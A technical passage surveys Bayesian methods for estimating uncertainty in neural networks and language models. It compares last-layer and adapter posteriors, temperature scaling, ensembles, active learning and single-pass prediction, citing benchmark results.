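where $J_l$ and $P_l$ are the Jacobian and the precision for layer $l$. A last-layer posterior keeps one term. Suppose the last layer contributes 1 to the variance for each of two inputs, and the earlier layers contribute 1 for input A and 9 for input B. The full variances are 2 and 10, but the last-layer variances are both 1. Widening the prior can fix the average but can't separate A from B. The shortcut works if the terms rise and fall together across inputs. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) rejects the shortcut for image-type generators because it discards the sensitivity to earlier layers.

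*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) supports the shortcut of treating only the last layer as uncertain. It draws weights from the posterior of the linearized network by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights, then running gradient descent until the linearized outputs on the training data match the original outputs again. The remaining noise lies in directions that the data do not constrain. The paper does this once for all the weights and once for the last layer only.

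On image classifiers up to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, neither the full version nor the last-layer version was consistently better at identifying mistakes or unfamiliar images. Another test used a GPT-2 with 124 million weights, fine-tuned to judge film reviews, and measured how well the variance of its predictions separated right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.842 for all weights and 0.823 for the last layer, a difference within the variation between runs. The full version took 2.55 hours and 71 GB, and the last-layer version took 0.26 hours and 21 GB.

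Wilson and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features and hardly at all from the features themselves. Their theory for untrained networks has one exception, when there are far more training examples than units in a layer. Pretraining is an extreme case, since two trillion tokens and a width of 4,096 give about 500 million tokens per unit. The exception disappeared after training in their small tests, but the GPT-2 test used film reviews, so it can't show whether the same happens for facts learned in pretraining.

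Influence functions use the same inverse curvature as a Laplace posterior, and research on them gives a reason to doubt that the final layer alone is enough. Grosse and colleagues split the influence scores of their 52-billion-weight model by layer. For a prompt about measuring inflation, the most influential texts for the upper and lower layers contained the phrase "consumer price index". The top text for the middle layers didn't contain that phrase, but discussed the trade deficit, consumer confidence and personal income. They concluded that every part of the model contributes to generalization in its own way, and that scores from the final layer alone probably miss important patterns.

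Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested how useful different layers are for finding bad training examples. They added noise to the training data, removed the 30% of examples with the worst influence scores, and retrained. In language models of up to seven billion weights, influence estimates from middle attention layers were better than those from the first or last layers.

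Influence scores are imperfect evidence, though. *Under the Influence* retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled data to check them, and found that the highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. A last-layer posterior may also be useful even when the influence is in the middle layers. An unfamiliar subject may produce unusual features at the top of the network, which raise the last layer's variance even if the missing knowledge belongs in the middle. The last-layer posterior can flag such a question, but it can't represent the different answers that other middle-layer weights would have given.

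### Uncertainty left over from pretraining

Samplawski and colleagues say that an adapter posterior still captures uncertainty in the full weight space. But it treats the pretrained weights $W_0$ as known. If $\hat p$ is the probability that the adapted model gives to an answer, its full variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{W_0}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat p \mid W_0)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{W_0}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid W_0]\big).$$

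An adapter posterior estimates the variance inside the first term, for one value of $W_0$. Suppose three equally good pretraining runs led to average probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and adapter draws varied with a standard deviation of 0.05 around each. A user with one of these models would see a standard deviation of 0.05, but the standard deviation over draws from all three is 0.17.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much disagreement between models shared pretraining removes. They trained small Transformers to predict web text one character at a time. Some models trained independently from different starting weights. Others shared the first part of training, then continued separately with the remaining data in different orders. The spread, which measures disagreement, is the average loss of the single models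 minus the loss of their pooled prediction.

If models share a fraction $b/T$ of their training, the share of the spread that they lose is approximately

$$0.857\,\Big(\frac{b}{T}\Big)^{0.445}.$$

Sharing the first 2.5% of training removes about 17% of the spread, and sharing half removes 63%. By the formula, sharing 90% would remove 82%, but the experiment shared at most 62.5%. The formula must fail when nearly all training is shared, because models that share all their training are identical and have no spread.

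LoRA adapters lost even more of the spread. Pairs of adapters trained from the 62.5% checkpoint had a quarter to a half of the spread of full models that continued from it. By the formula, that is roughly 8% to 15% of the spread between independent models. Raising the rank to half the model's width still recovered less than half of the full models' spread.

These adapters continued the original training. Most users instead adapt a model to a new task, where a small data set leaves the adapters more room to differ. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which LoRA ensembles had good diversity and calibration in classification, but the models they were compared with also shared a pretrained backbone.

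Pretraining again with a weight posterior would not necessarily restore the spread. IVON learns one mean and the variances around it, so its draws all stay near one solution. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues see the same limit in any method that approximates uncertainty around a single trained model. Gillis and Trappenberg find the strongest uncertainty estimates only in methods that combine complete networks from several separate solutions. Comparing even independent models doesn't reveal errors they all share, for instance because they are all too small, so no posterior over one architecture would account for those errors.

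### Pretraining posteriors as priors

Fine-tuning can carry over some uncertainty from pretraining if the posterior from pretraining becomes the prior for the new task. In *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022), the posterior over all the backbone's weights is

$$p(w \mid D_{\text{new}}) \propto p(D_{\text{new}} \mid w)\; \mathcal{N}\big(w;\, \bar w,\, \lambda\Sigma\big).$$

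SWAG estimates the mean $\bar w$ and covariance $\Sigma$ from a short continuation of pretraining. The factor $\lambda \ge 1$, chosen on held-out data, widens the prior because the new task differs from the old one. The new output layers have an ordinary zero-centred prior. The team drew ten weight settings by Markov chain Monte Carlo.

The factor $\lambda$ makes a large difference. Suppose pretraining leaves a weight at 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the new data alone would put it at 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight barely moves, to 0.801. With $\lambda = 100$, the prior's standard deviation rises to 0.05, matching that of the new data, and the weight moves to 0.85.

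The main tests used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels. Priors fitted to pretraining beat ordinary fine-tuning on four image classification tasks, most clearly with medium-sized data sets. Averaging over the posterior helped further and gave the best NLL. It also beat an ensemble of ten fine-tuned networks, which all started from the same weights and made similar predictions. The prior's covariance mattered as well as its mean, and accuracy rose sharply when the prior included a few correlated directions in addition to a separate variance for each weight. The per-weight variances of an IVON-pretrained model might therefore make a weaker prior.

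Fitting the prior took about as much computation as 30 passes over the pretraining images. Language models are trained with only a few passes over their text, so a developer would need a fit that takes less computation, for instance one that uses K-FAC curvature on a sample. The developer could then publish the covariance with the weights, and users would need neither the data nor the extra training.

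Cinquin and colleagues object that a prior taken from data is not strictly Bayesian. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reply that any informative prior comes from earlier data, and that it is legitimate if those data are not used again in the likelihood. Bayes' rule supports them. If two data sets are independent given the weights, then

$$p(w \mid D_1, D_2) \propto p(D_2 \mid w)\; p(w \mid D_1),$$

so using the old posterior as the new prior gives the same result as processing all the data at once. The objection does apply to the speech model of Xue and colleagues, which used the same words for the prior and the likelihood. If those words give a weight a precision of 400, counting them twice gives 800 and makes the standard deviation about 30% too small.

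The factor $\lambda$ is harder to justify. Multiplying the covariance by 100 amounts to giving each pretraining example a hundredth of its usual weight. That is a reasonable way to treat the old task as only partly relevant, but the value of $\lambda$ comes from held-out scores, much like the temperature of a cold posterior.

### The Kalman Bayesian Transformer

Sequential updating also suits a device that receives data one example at a time and cannot store them. In *Kalman Bayesian Transformer*, Jing, Wright and colleagues (2025) freeze a pretrained Transformer except for its final linear layer, which they replace with a small Bayesian network. The network's starting means reproduce the old layer exactly because each hidden layer passes a positive and a negative copy of its input through the ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero, and the next layer recombines them.

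After example $k$, the posterior becomes the prior for the next one:

$$p(w \mid D^{k}) \propto p(w \mid D^{k-1})\; p(X^k, Y^k \mid w).$$

The forward pass computes the mean and covariance of every layer's output with formulas, so the method draws no samples. The softmax has no exact formula, so a linear approximation replaces it. The backward pass starts from the correct answer and corrects each layer with the equations of a Kalman smoother, a standard tool for tracking moving objects. If $u$ is a layer's output before the activation and a plus sign marks corrected values, the weights change by

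$$K = \Sigma_{wu}\Sigma_{uu}^{-1}, \qquad \mu_w^+ = \mu_w + K(\mu_u^+ - \mu_u), \qquad \Sigma_w^+ = \Sigma_w + K(\Sigma_{uu}^+ - \Sigma_{uu})K^\top .$$

Suppose a weight has mean 0.8 and variance 0.04, and its input is 2. The output then has mean 1.6 and variance 0.16, and its covariance with the weight is 0.08, so $K = 0.08/0.16 = 0.5$. If the correct answer moves the output's mean to 2.0 and its variance to 0.04, the weight's mean rises to 1.0 and its variance falls to 0.01. The update moves uncertain weights much more than well-determined ones, which protects old knowledge.

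The test model was tiny, with two layers and a hidden width of 16. It had learned to balance a pendulum on a cart, then had to adapt to a pendulum ten times heavier and ten times longer from 400 examples. The Bayesian method, which stores one example at a time, balanced the new pendulum more often than ordinary retraining with 10 to 50 examples in memory, and took less time per example. Retraining often got worse as new examples replaced old ones, but the Bayesian method did not.

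The predicted uncertainty correctly rose when Jing and colleagues added noise to the training targets, but this is aleatoric uncertainty. The prior takes only its mean from pretraining. Its starting variance is a small constant that keeps the matrix inversions stable, so the prior contains no information about how uncertain the weights remain after pretraining. The full covariance over a layer's weights is also practical only at this size.

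### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have pretrained a Bayesian language model and compared it, on the same tests, with an ordinary model of the same size given a posterior after training. Cinquin and colleagues made a similar comparison with Transformers of about 25,000 weights, which are too small to have any pretraining to preserve. On MNIST, a Laplace posterior added to a trained network had a better NLL than Dirichlet attention trained from scratch, but a worse one than Gaussian attention.

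The GPT-2 experiments with IVON compared two models of 125 million weights trained on the same text, one with AdamW and one with IVON. Nobody reported fitting a posterior to the AdamW model, although K-FAC factors for its layers would take less than 2 GB. With that posterior, one could test whether variances learned during pretraining detect gaps in knowledge better than variances fitted afterwards, by asking both models about common and rare subjects with the same number of weight draws.

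The experiment would also need several independently pretrained AdamW models, as in Ravanbakhsh et al. Without them, a tie between the IVON model and the converted one could mean that both posteriors are adequate, or that both miss the disagreement between separate pretraining runs.

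## Whether the added uncertainty repays its cost

A weight posterior that misses part of the uncertainty can still be worth using if it improves predictions enough to justify the extra forward passes. Papers on Bayesian adapters usually measure the improvement against an ordinary fine-tuned adapter, which is often badly overconfident. Bayesian adapters look less impressive when compared with another remedy for overconfidence that needs much less compute.

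### Temperature scaling

The cheap remedy is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in their 2017 paper on calibration. A classifier gives each possible answer $k$ a score $z_k$, and the method divides every score by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The user picks the temperature $T$ with the lowest NLL on held-out labelled examples. If two answers have scores 3 apart, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 0.95 at $T = 1$ and 0.82 at $T = 2$. The weights stay the same, and each prediction still takes one forward pass.

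Temperature scaling never changes which answer scores highest, so it can't improve accuracy. It also applies the same temperature to every question. Suppose a model answers 200 yes-or-no questions with confidence 0.95, and gets 95 of 100 right on a familiar subject but only 65 of 100 on an unfamiliar one. A temperature of about 2.1 lowers all 200 confidences to 0.80, which matches the overall accuracy and makes the ECE zero. But the model is now too cautious on the familiar subject and still too confident on the unfamiliar one. A good posterior would lower the confidence mainly on the unfamiliar subject, which could justify ten forward passes.

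### The Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Samplawski and colleagues built their benchmark, released in June 2026, to test where Bayesian adapters help. It uses one training pipeline to compare Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL (the team's own method) and Training-Free Bayesianization with ordinary LoRA (with and without weight decay), temperature scaling, ensembles of ten separately trained adapters, and dropout at prediction time. The text models are five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Three other models, with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights, also take images as input. All use the usual rank-8 adapters. Each sampling method averages ten draws, and the results are averages over four training runs.

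The team objects to the question sets that earlier papers used because fine-tuning hardly changes the results on them. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On such a set, a Bayesian adapter can do little except adjust the model's confidence in answers it could already give, which the team calls "a very expensive and complex in-distribution calibration process".

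They therefore added tasks that leave more room for learning. In Circuit Logic, the model works out whether a drawn circuit outputs true or false, and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%. In SymbolicRegressionQA, the model picks the formula that produced a plotted curve, and accuracy rose from 67.3% to 96.6%. On SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 89.2%. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, fine-tuning barely raised accuracy (50.2% to 51.3%) and worsened the NLL from 1.75 to 4.76.

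### Bayesian adapters against temperature scaling

On OpenBookQA, a commonly used question set, temperature scaling and BLoB had NLLs within 0.005 of each other at four of the five model sizes. At the smallest size, BLoB's was 0.04 lower. At 8 billion weights, the NLL was 0.350 for the ordinary adapter, 0.221 with temperature scaling, 0.217 with BLoB and 0.210 with ScalaBL.

Larger models had less calibration error to correct, as in ScalaBL's earlier tests on Qwen2.5. On ARC-Easy, the ordinary adapter's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.168 on a model with 0.6 billion weights to 0.017 on one with 14 billion.

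The Bayesian methods gave little advantage on unfamiliar subjects, where they should help. Adapters for the smallest model were trained on OpenBookQA and tested on other school and university subjects. On biology, the NLL was 1.78 for the ordinary adapter, 1.15 with temperature scaling and 1.14 with BLoB. In another test, adapters trained on circuit drawings were tested on the same problems written as formulas, and vice versa. All the methods did well going from drawings to formulas, but none did well in the other direction.

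Two Bayesian methods failed to learn on small models. After training on 640 Winogrande puzzles, the 0.6-billion-weight model was right 50.1% of the time with BLoB, which is no better than guessing, and 57.4% with the ordinary adapter. ScalaBL was also near chance on the 1.7-billion-weight model, at 51.0% against 59.7% for the ordinary adapter. BLoB still had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of all the methods, 0.016, because its confidence, about 50%, matched its accuracy.

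Winogrande has training sets of several sizes and a shared test set, so it shows how the benefit changes with the amount of training data. The table gives the NLL for the 8-billion-weight model.

| Training examples | Ordinary adapter | Temperature scaling | BLoB | ScalaBL | Training-Free Bayesianization | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.030 | 0.636 | 0.722 | 0.803 | 2.060 | 0.652 |
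| 640 | 2.614 | 0.583 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 1.867 | 0.605 |
| 2,558 | 1.415 | 0.516 | 0.439 | 0.438 | 0.993 | 0.466 |
| 10,234 | 0.362 | 0.369 | 0.356 | 0.390 | 0.361 | 0.338 |

With 10,234 examples, the methods perform similarly. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce. One reason is that a posterior narrows with more data.

The training schedule is another likely cause. Every run lasted 5,000 steps of four examples, which is 125 passes over the smallest set but only two over the largest. Stopping the small runs earlier would probably have made the ordinary adapter less overconfident. The schedule probably also explains the poor results of Training-Free Bayesianization, which adds very little noise to an overfitted adapter.

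The comparison favours temperature scaling in one respect, because it supplies the labelled examples that the method needs and the adapter has not seen. Winogrande's held-out set has 30,164 of them, 47 times as many as the 640 puzzles used for training. Anyone with that many labels would train on them. However, fitting a single temperature takes far fewer labels, and OpenBookQA's held-out set has only 500.

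### Ten draws or a larger model

The benchmark also measured speed and memory at prediction time. The sampling methods ran the whole network once per draw, so all were much slower than a single pass, and none was clearly the fastest. Their peak memory was the same as an ordinary adapter's because they computed the draws one after another. Laplace-LoRA doesn't run the network repeatedly, but it was also slower than an ordinary adapter and needed far more memory, a gap that grew with model size.

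Laplace-LoRA's results were also uneven. For a model with 8 billion weights, its ECE on ARC-Challenge was 0.429, compared with 0.079 for the ordinary adapter, but it had the lowest NLL of any method on the largest Winogrande set.

Someone with enough computation for ten passes through a model could run a larger model instead. The next table compares BLoB with ten draws on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 to temperature scaling on the 14-billion-weight version. A pass through the larger model takes about 1.75 times the computation of a pass through the smaller one, so the Bayesian option takes nearly six times as much computation in total.

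| Test | 8 billion weights, BLoB: accuracy | NLL | 14 billion weights, temperature scaling: accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 92.3% | 0.217 | 94.6% | 0.158 |
| ARC-Challenge | 91.7% | 0.258 | 93.5% | 0.219 |
| Winogrande, 160 examples | 73.9% | 0.722 | 74.1% | 0.582 |
| Winogrande, 640 examples | 77.1% | 0.613 | 78.6% | 0.531 |
| Winogrande, 2,558 examples | 82.6% | 0.439 | 84.7% | 0.491 |
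| Winogrande, 10,234 examples | 85.0% | 0.356 | 88.5% | 0.317 |

The larger model was always more accurate and had better NLL in all but one row. Ten draws make more sense for a user whose hardware can't hold a larger model.

### Corrupted images and scarce labels

Bayesian methods did better in tests of whether a model lowers its confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Samplawski's team added random noise to the SLAKE scans, up to a standard deviation of 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary adapters were still confident in their wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA were much less confident in theirs. Temperature scaling was again competitive. The test measured uncertainty only on wrong answers, so a method that lowered its confidence on every answer would also do well.

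In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, a small Transformer trained on modular arithmetic had to infer each rule from examples in its prompt. Its epistemic uncertainty rose when random numbers replaced some of the example answers. The increase was larger with a last-layer Laplace posterior than with IVON.

The clearest benefit came in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label. The team used SymbolicRegressionQA and an image-reading model with 8 billion weights:

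1. Label ten random examples.
2. Train a new adapter on all the labelled examples, for 1,000 steps.
3. Score 1,000 unlabelled examples drawn at random from the pool.
4. Label the ten with the highest scores, add them to the training set, and return to step 2.

With ordinary adapters and temperature scaling, each example's score was the entropy of its predicted probabilities. With the Bayesian methods, it was BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), the same entropy difference that Jiang and Park used to measure disagreement between draws. If all ten draws give a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 and BALD is zero. If five give 0.95 and five give 0.05, the entropy is still 0.69, but BALD is 0.49 because the draws disagree, and a label would settle the disagreement.

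Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than the ordinary adapters and temperature scaling. The team suspects that a few dozen examples are too few for Laplace-LoRA to estimate the curvature. ScalaBL did particularly well, perhaps because its tiny posterior prevents overfitting. Ensembles and Training-Free Bayesianization also did well, but BLoB was no better than dropout. The NLL gain comes from both better-chosen examples and better-scaled confidence, so it doesn't show how much the choice of examples alone contributed.

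With all 10,000 training examples, the advantage on this task disappeared. The ordinary adapter's NLL was 0.092, against 0.102 for BLoB and 0.141 for ScalaBL. On MathVerse, which has only 1,465 training examples, ScalaBL raised accuracy from 51.3% to 58.4%, which temperature scaling can't do.

Active learning also makes the computation easy to justify. Scoring 1,000 candidates with ten draws each takes 10,000 forward passes per round, while labeling the ten selected candidates may require an expert such as a radiologist or an engineer.

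### The posterior mean

Chen (2026), in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, measured how much of the benefit remains when a model trained with IVON runs only once, with its mean weights. Chen used LoRA adapters to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with about three billion weights that accepts sound, on multiple-choice questions about recordings. The table gives averages over ten runs and three kinds of question (whale and dolphin calls, the timing of sounds, and everyday scenes). Coverage is the largest share of questions the model can answer with at most 5% of its answers wrong, if it declines the questions it is least sure of.

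| Method | Passes per question | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 80.1% | 0.162 | 0.88 | 46.8% |
| IVON, mean weights | 1 | 80.4% | 0.117 | 0.68 | 57.0% |
| IVON, eight draws | 8 | 80.4% | 0.100 | 0.62 | 59.0% |

The mean weights alone gave about three quarters of the improvement in ECE and NLL and more than four fifths of the gain in coverage. This agrees with the Llama-3.2-3B comparison, where IVON's mean weights were as accurate as its average over draws. Chen compared IVON only with AdamW, and temperature scaling might have matched IVON's ECE. It would be less likely to match the coverage, which depends on how confidence ranks the questions. Temperature scaling doesn't change that ranking when there are two possible answers and changes it only indirectly when there are more.

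With eight draws, the model could answer 20 more questions in every thousand, but this took 7,000 extra passes, or 350 for each additional question answered. The extra computation is worthwhile if a person would otherwise have to answer those questions. Using four or fewer draws to save computation could make accuracy and coverage worse than with the mean weights, because averaging so few noisy networks doesn't remove enough of the noise.

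### Single-pass prediction

Averaging over draws is still the usual way to predict with a weight posterior. Li, Klasson and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, replace it with a single pass that carries a mean and a variance for every unit. Suppose a layer's inputs have means $m_j$ and variances $v_j$, its weights have means $\mu_{ij}$ and variances $\sigma_{ij}^2$, and all of them are independent. The output then has

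$$\text{mean}_i = \sum_j \mu_{ij} m_j, \qquad \text{variance}_i = \sum_j \Big[\sigma_{ij}^2\,(m_j^2 + v_j) + \mu_{ij}^2\, v_j\Big].$$

Suppose a weight has mean 0.8 and variance 0.04, and its input has mean 2 and variance 0.25. The output then has mean 1.6 and variance $0.17 + 0.16 = 0.33$. The method treats this output as Gaussian and approximates the activation function $g$ by its tangent at the mean, which multiplies the variance by $g'(\text{mean})^2$. Each layer needs three matrix products instead of the one in an ordinary pass, so the computation roughly triples rather than growing tenfold.

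The tangent approximation can be badly wrong. If a ReLU unit's input has mean −0.1 and variance 0.33, the tangent is flat, so the method returns exactly zero with zero variance, although 43% of draws would be positive. Treating units in a layer as independent is also an approximation, because they share the same uncertain inputs. Li and colleagues tested the method on fully connected networks, an image Transformer and GPT-2. For long answers, the variance at each token doesn't show whether a single draw of the weights would have favoured a different answer throughout.

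Other single-pass methods drop the weight posterior and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg rate some of these among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with a small fraction of the computation an ensemble needs. Detecting such inputs well therefore doesn't require averaging over complete networks.

### Distillation

Distillation moves the cost of averaging from use to training. A developer computes the ten-draw average $\bar p$ for many inputs, then trains one ordinary network $q$ to reproduce it by minimizing

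$$-\sum_y \bar p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x).$$

With a million training inputs, the averages take ten million passes. If the finished network then answers 100 million questions, it saves 900 million.

The distilled network learns the averaged probabilities but not how much the averaged models disagree, so it can't compute BALD, which the best result in the benchmark used. An extra output could predict the amount of disagreement, but like any learned output it would have to extrapolate on inputs unlike those used for distillation.

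### Uncertainty about written answers

Nearly all of these results concern multiple-choice questions, where a model's probability for each option is easy to read off. A written answer has no fixed list of options, and the same answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one particular sentence is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

The common substitute is self-consistency, asking the same model several times and checking whether the answers agree in meaning. It fails when a model confidently repeats the same wrong answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that, when one model's answers agree with each other, disagreement between models is higher if those answers are wrong. The method adds this disagreement as an epistemic uncertainty term. It needs only the models' generated text, not their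 weights or probabilities.

Suppose five answers from one model have an average similarity in meaning of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. If their similarity to other models' answers is 0.90, the answer is probably safe, but if it is 0.35, a user should check it. In MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, the other models are a small ensemble similar in size and architecture to the one under test.

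Checking a model's answers against those of other models competes directly with weight posteriors. Generating answers with three other models takes about as much computation as generating them with three more draws from an adapter posterior, but the other models were trained separately, while the draws share a backbone and most of its errors. Weight posteriors have had some success with written answers. Bayesian-LoRA lowered NLL on competition mathematics, and BAYESER improved calibration on programs. Neither result shows that draws around one model detect an error it confidently repeats as well as a second model does.

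### The dispute over Bayesian deep learning

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) make the general case that Bayesian methods are worth the extra work in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. In their example, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Llama 2 70B were asked in January 2024 whether a chemical formula, written as a string of symbols, stood for osmium tetroxide. Both answered yes, with stated confidence of 100% and 90% respectively, but the formula was that of sulfuric acid. They argue that Bayesian methods could express doubt in such cases, refer difficult decisions to people, learn from small data sets, and update a model as new data arrive. In a later article for Neptune (2025), they blamed bad decisions by deployed AI systems on researchers' habit of judging models by accuracy alone.

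The chemistry example shows that better uncertainty estimates are needed, but not that a weight posterior would provide them. The mistake came from pretraining, which an adapter posterior does not cover. The benchmark results also show that a single fitted temperature can correct much of the overconfidence.

Papamarkou and colleagues concede that estimating uncertainty should take no more computation than ordinary prediction, and that otherwise the money might be better spent on a more accurate model. The comparison between Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion weights is an example of this. They also say that the field needs more meaningful applications to show that its methods are more than a proof of concept. Active learning with scarce labels is the best such application so far. They expect the methods to be most valuable when a model works outside the range of its training data.

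*Position*, the 2026 paper in favour of sampling weights, argues that sampling now takes no more computation than ordinary optimization and that averaging the samples' predictions can improve them. But this comparison includes only the computation needed to obtain the samples, not the computation needed to average their predictions.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, raises a different problem, which more computation might make worse. Epistemic uncertainty is usually measured by disagreement between models, and Kirsch finds that this disagreement shrinks as networks get larger. The same happens when each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble. If the probabilities from single networks have a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of groups of 25 have a standard deviation of only 0.04. For predictions near 0.5, BALD, a measure of disagreement, then falls from about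 0.08 to 0.003, although no network has learned anything new. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves like an average over many smaller networks inside it. Two wide networks would then agree closely, even on inputs that their training gives them no basis for judging. Experiments showed this collapse in networks ranging from small fully connected ones to image Transformers.

Theory supports this for a simpler model, regression on many random features. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* proves that an infinite ensemble of such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between the members measures how much the predictions would change with more capacity, not how likely they are to be wrong.

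Kirsch recovers some of the lost uncertainty by extracting smaller networks from a large one and measuring the disagreement between them. The collapse is a property of particular ensembles, not of Bayes' rule. With standard priors, the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process whose variance stays above zero away from the training data. Approximations that stay close to one trained network do not guarantee this.

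On written answers, separately developed language models still disagree on many questions that one of them gets wrong, which suggests that the collapse is incomplete among current models. Part of that disagreement comes from differences in training data and fine-tuning, which a posterior over one model's weights does not capture.
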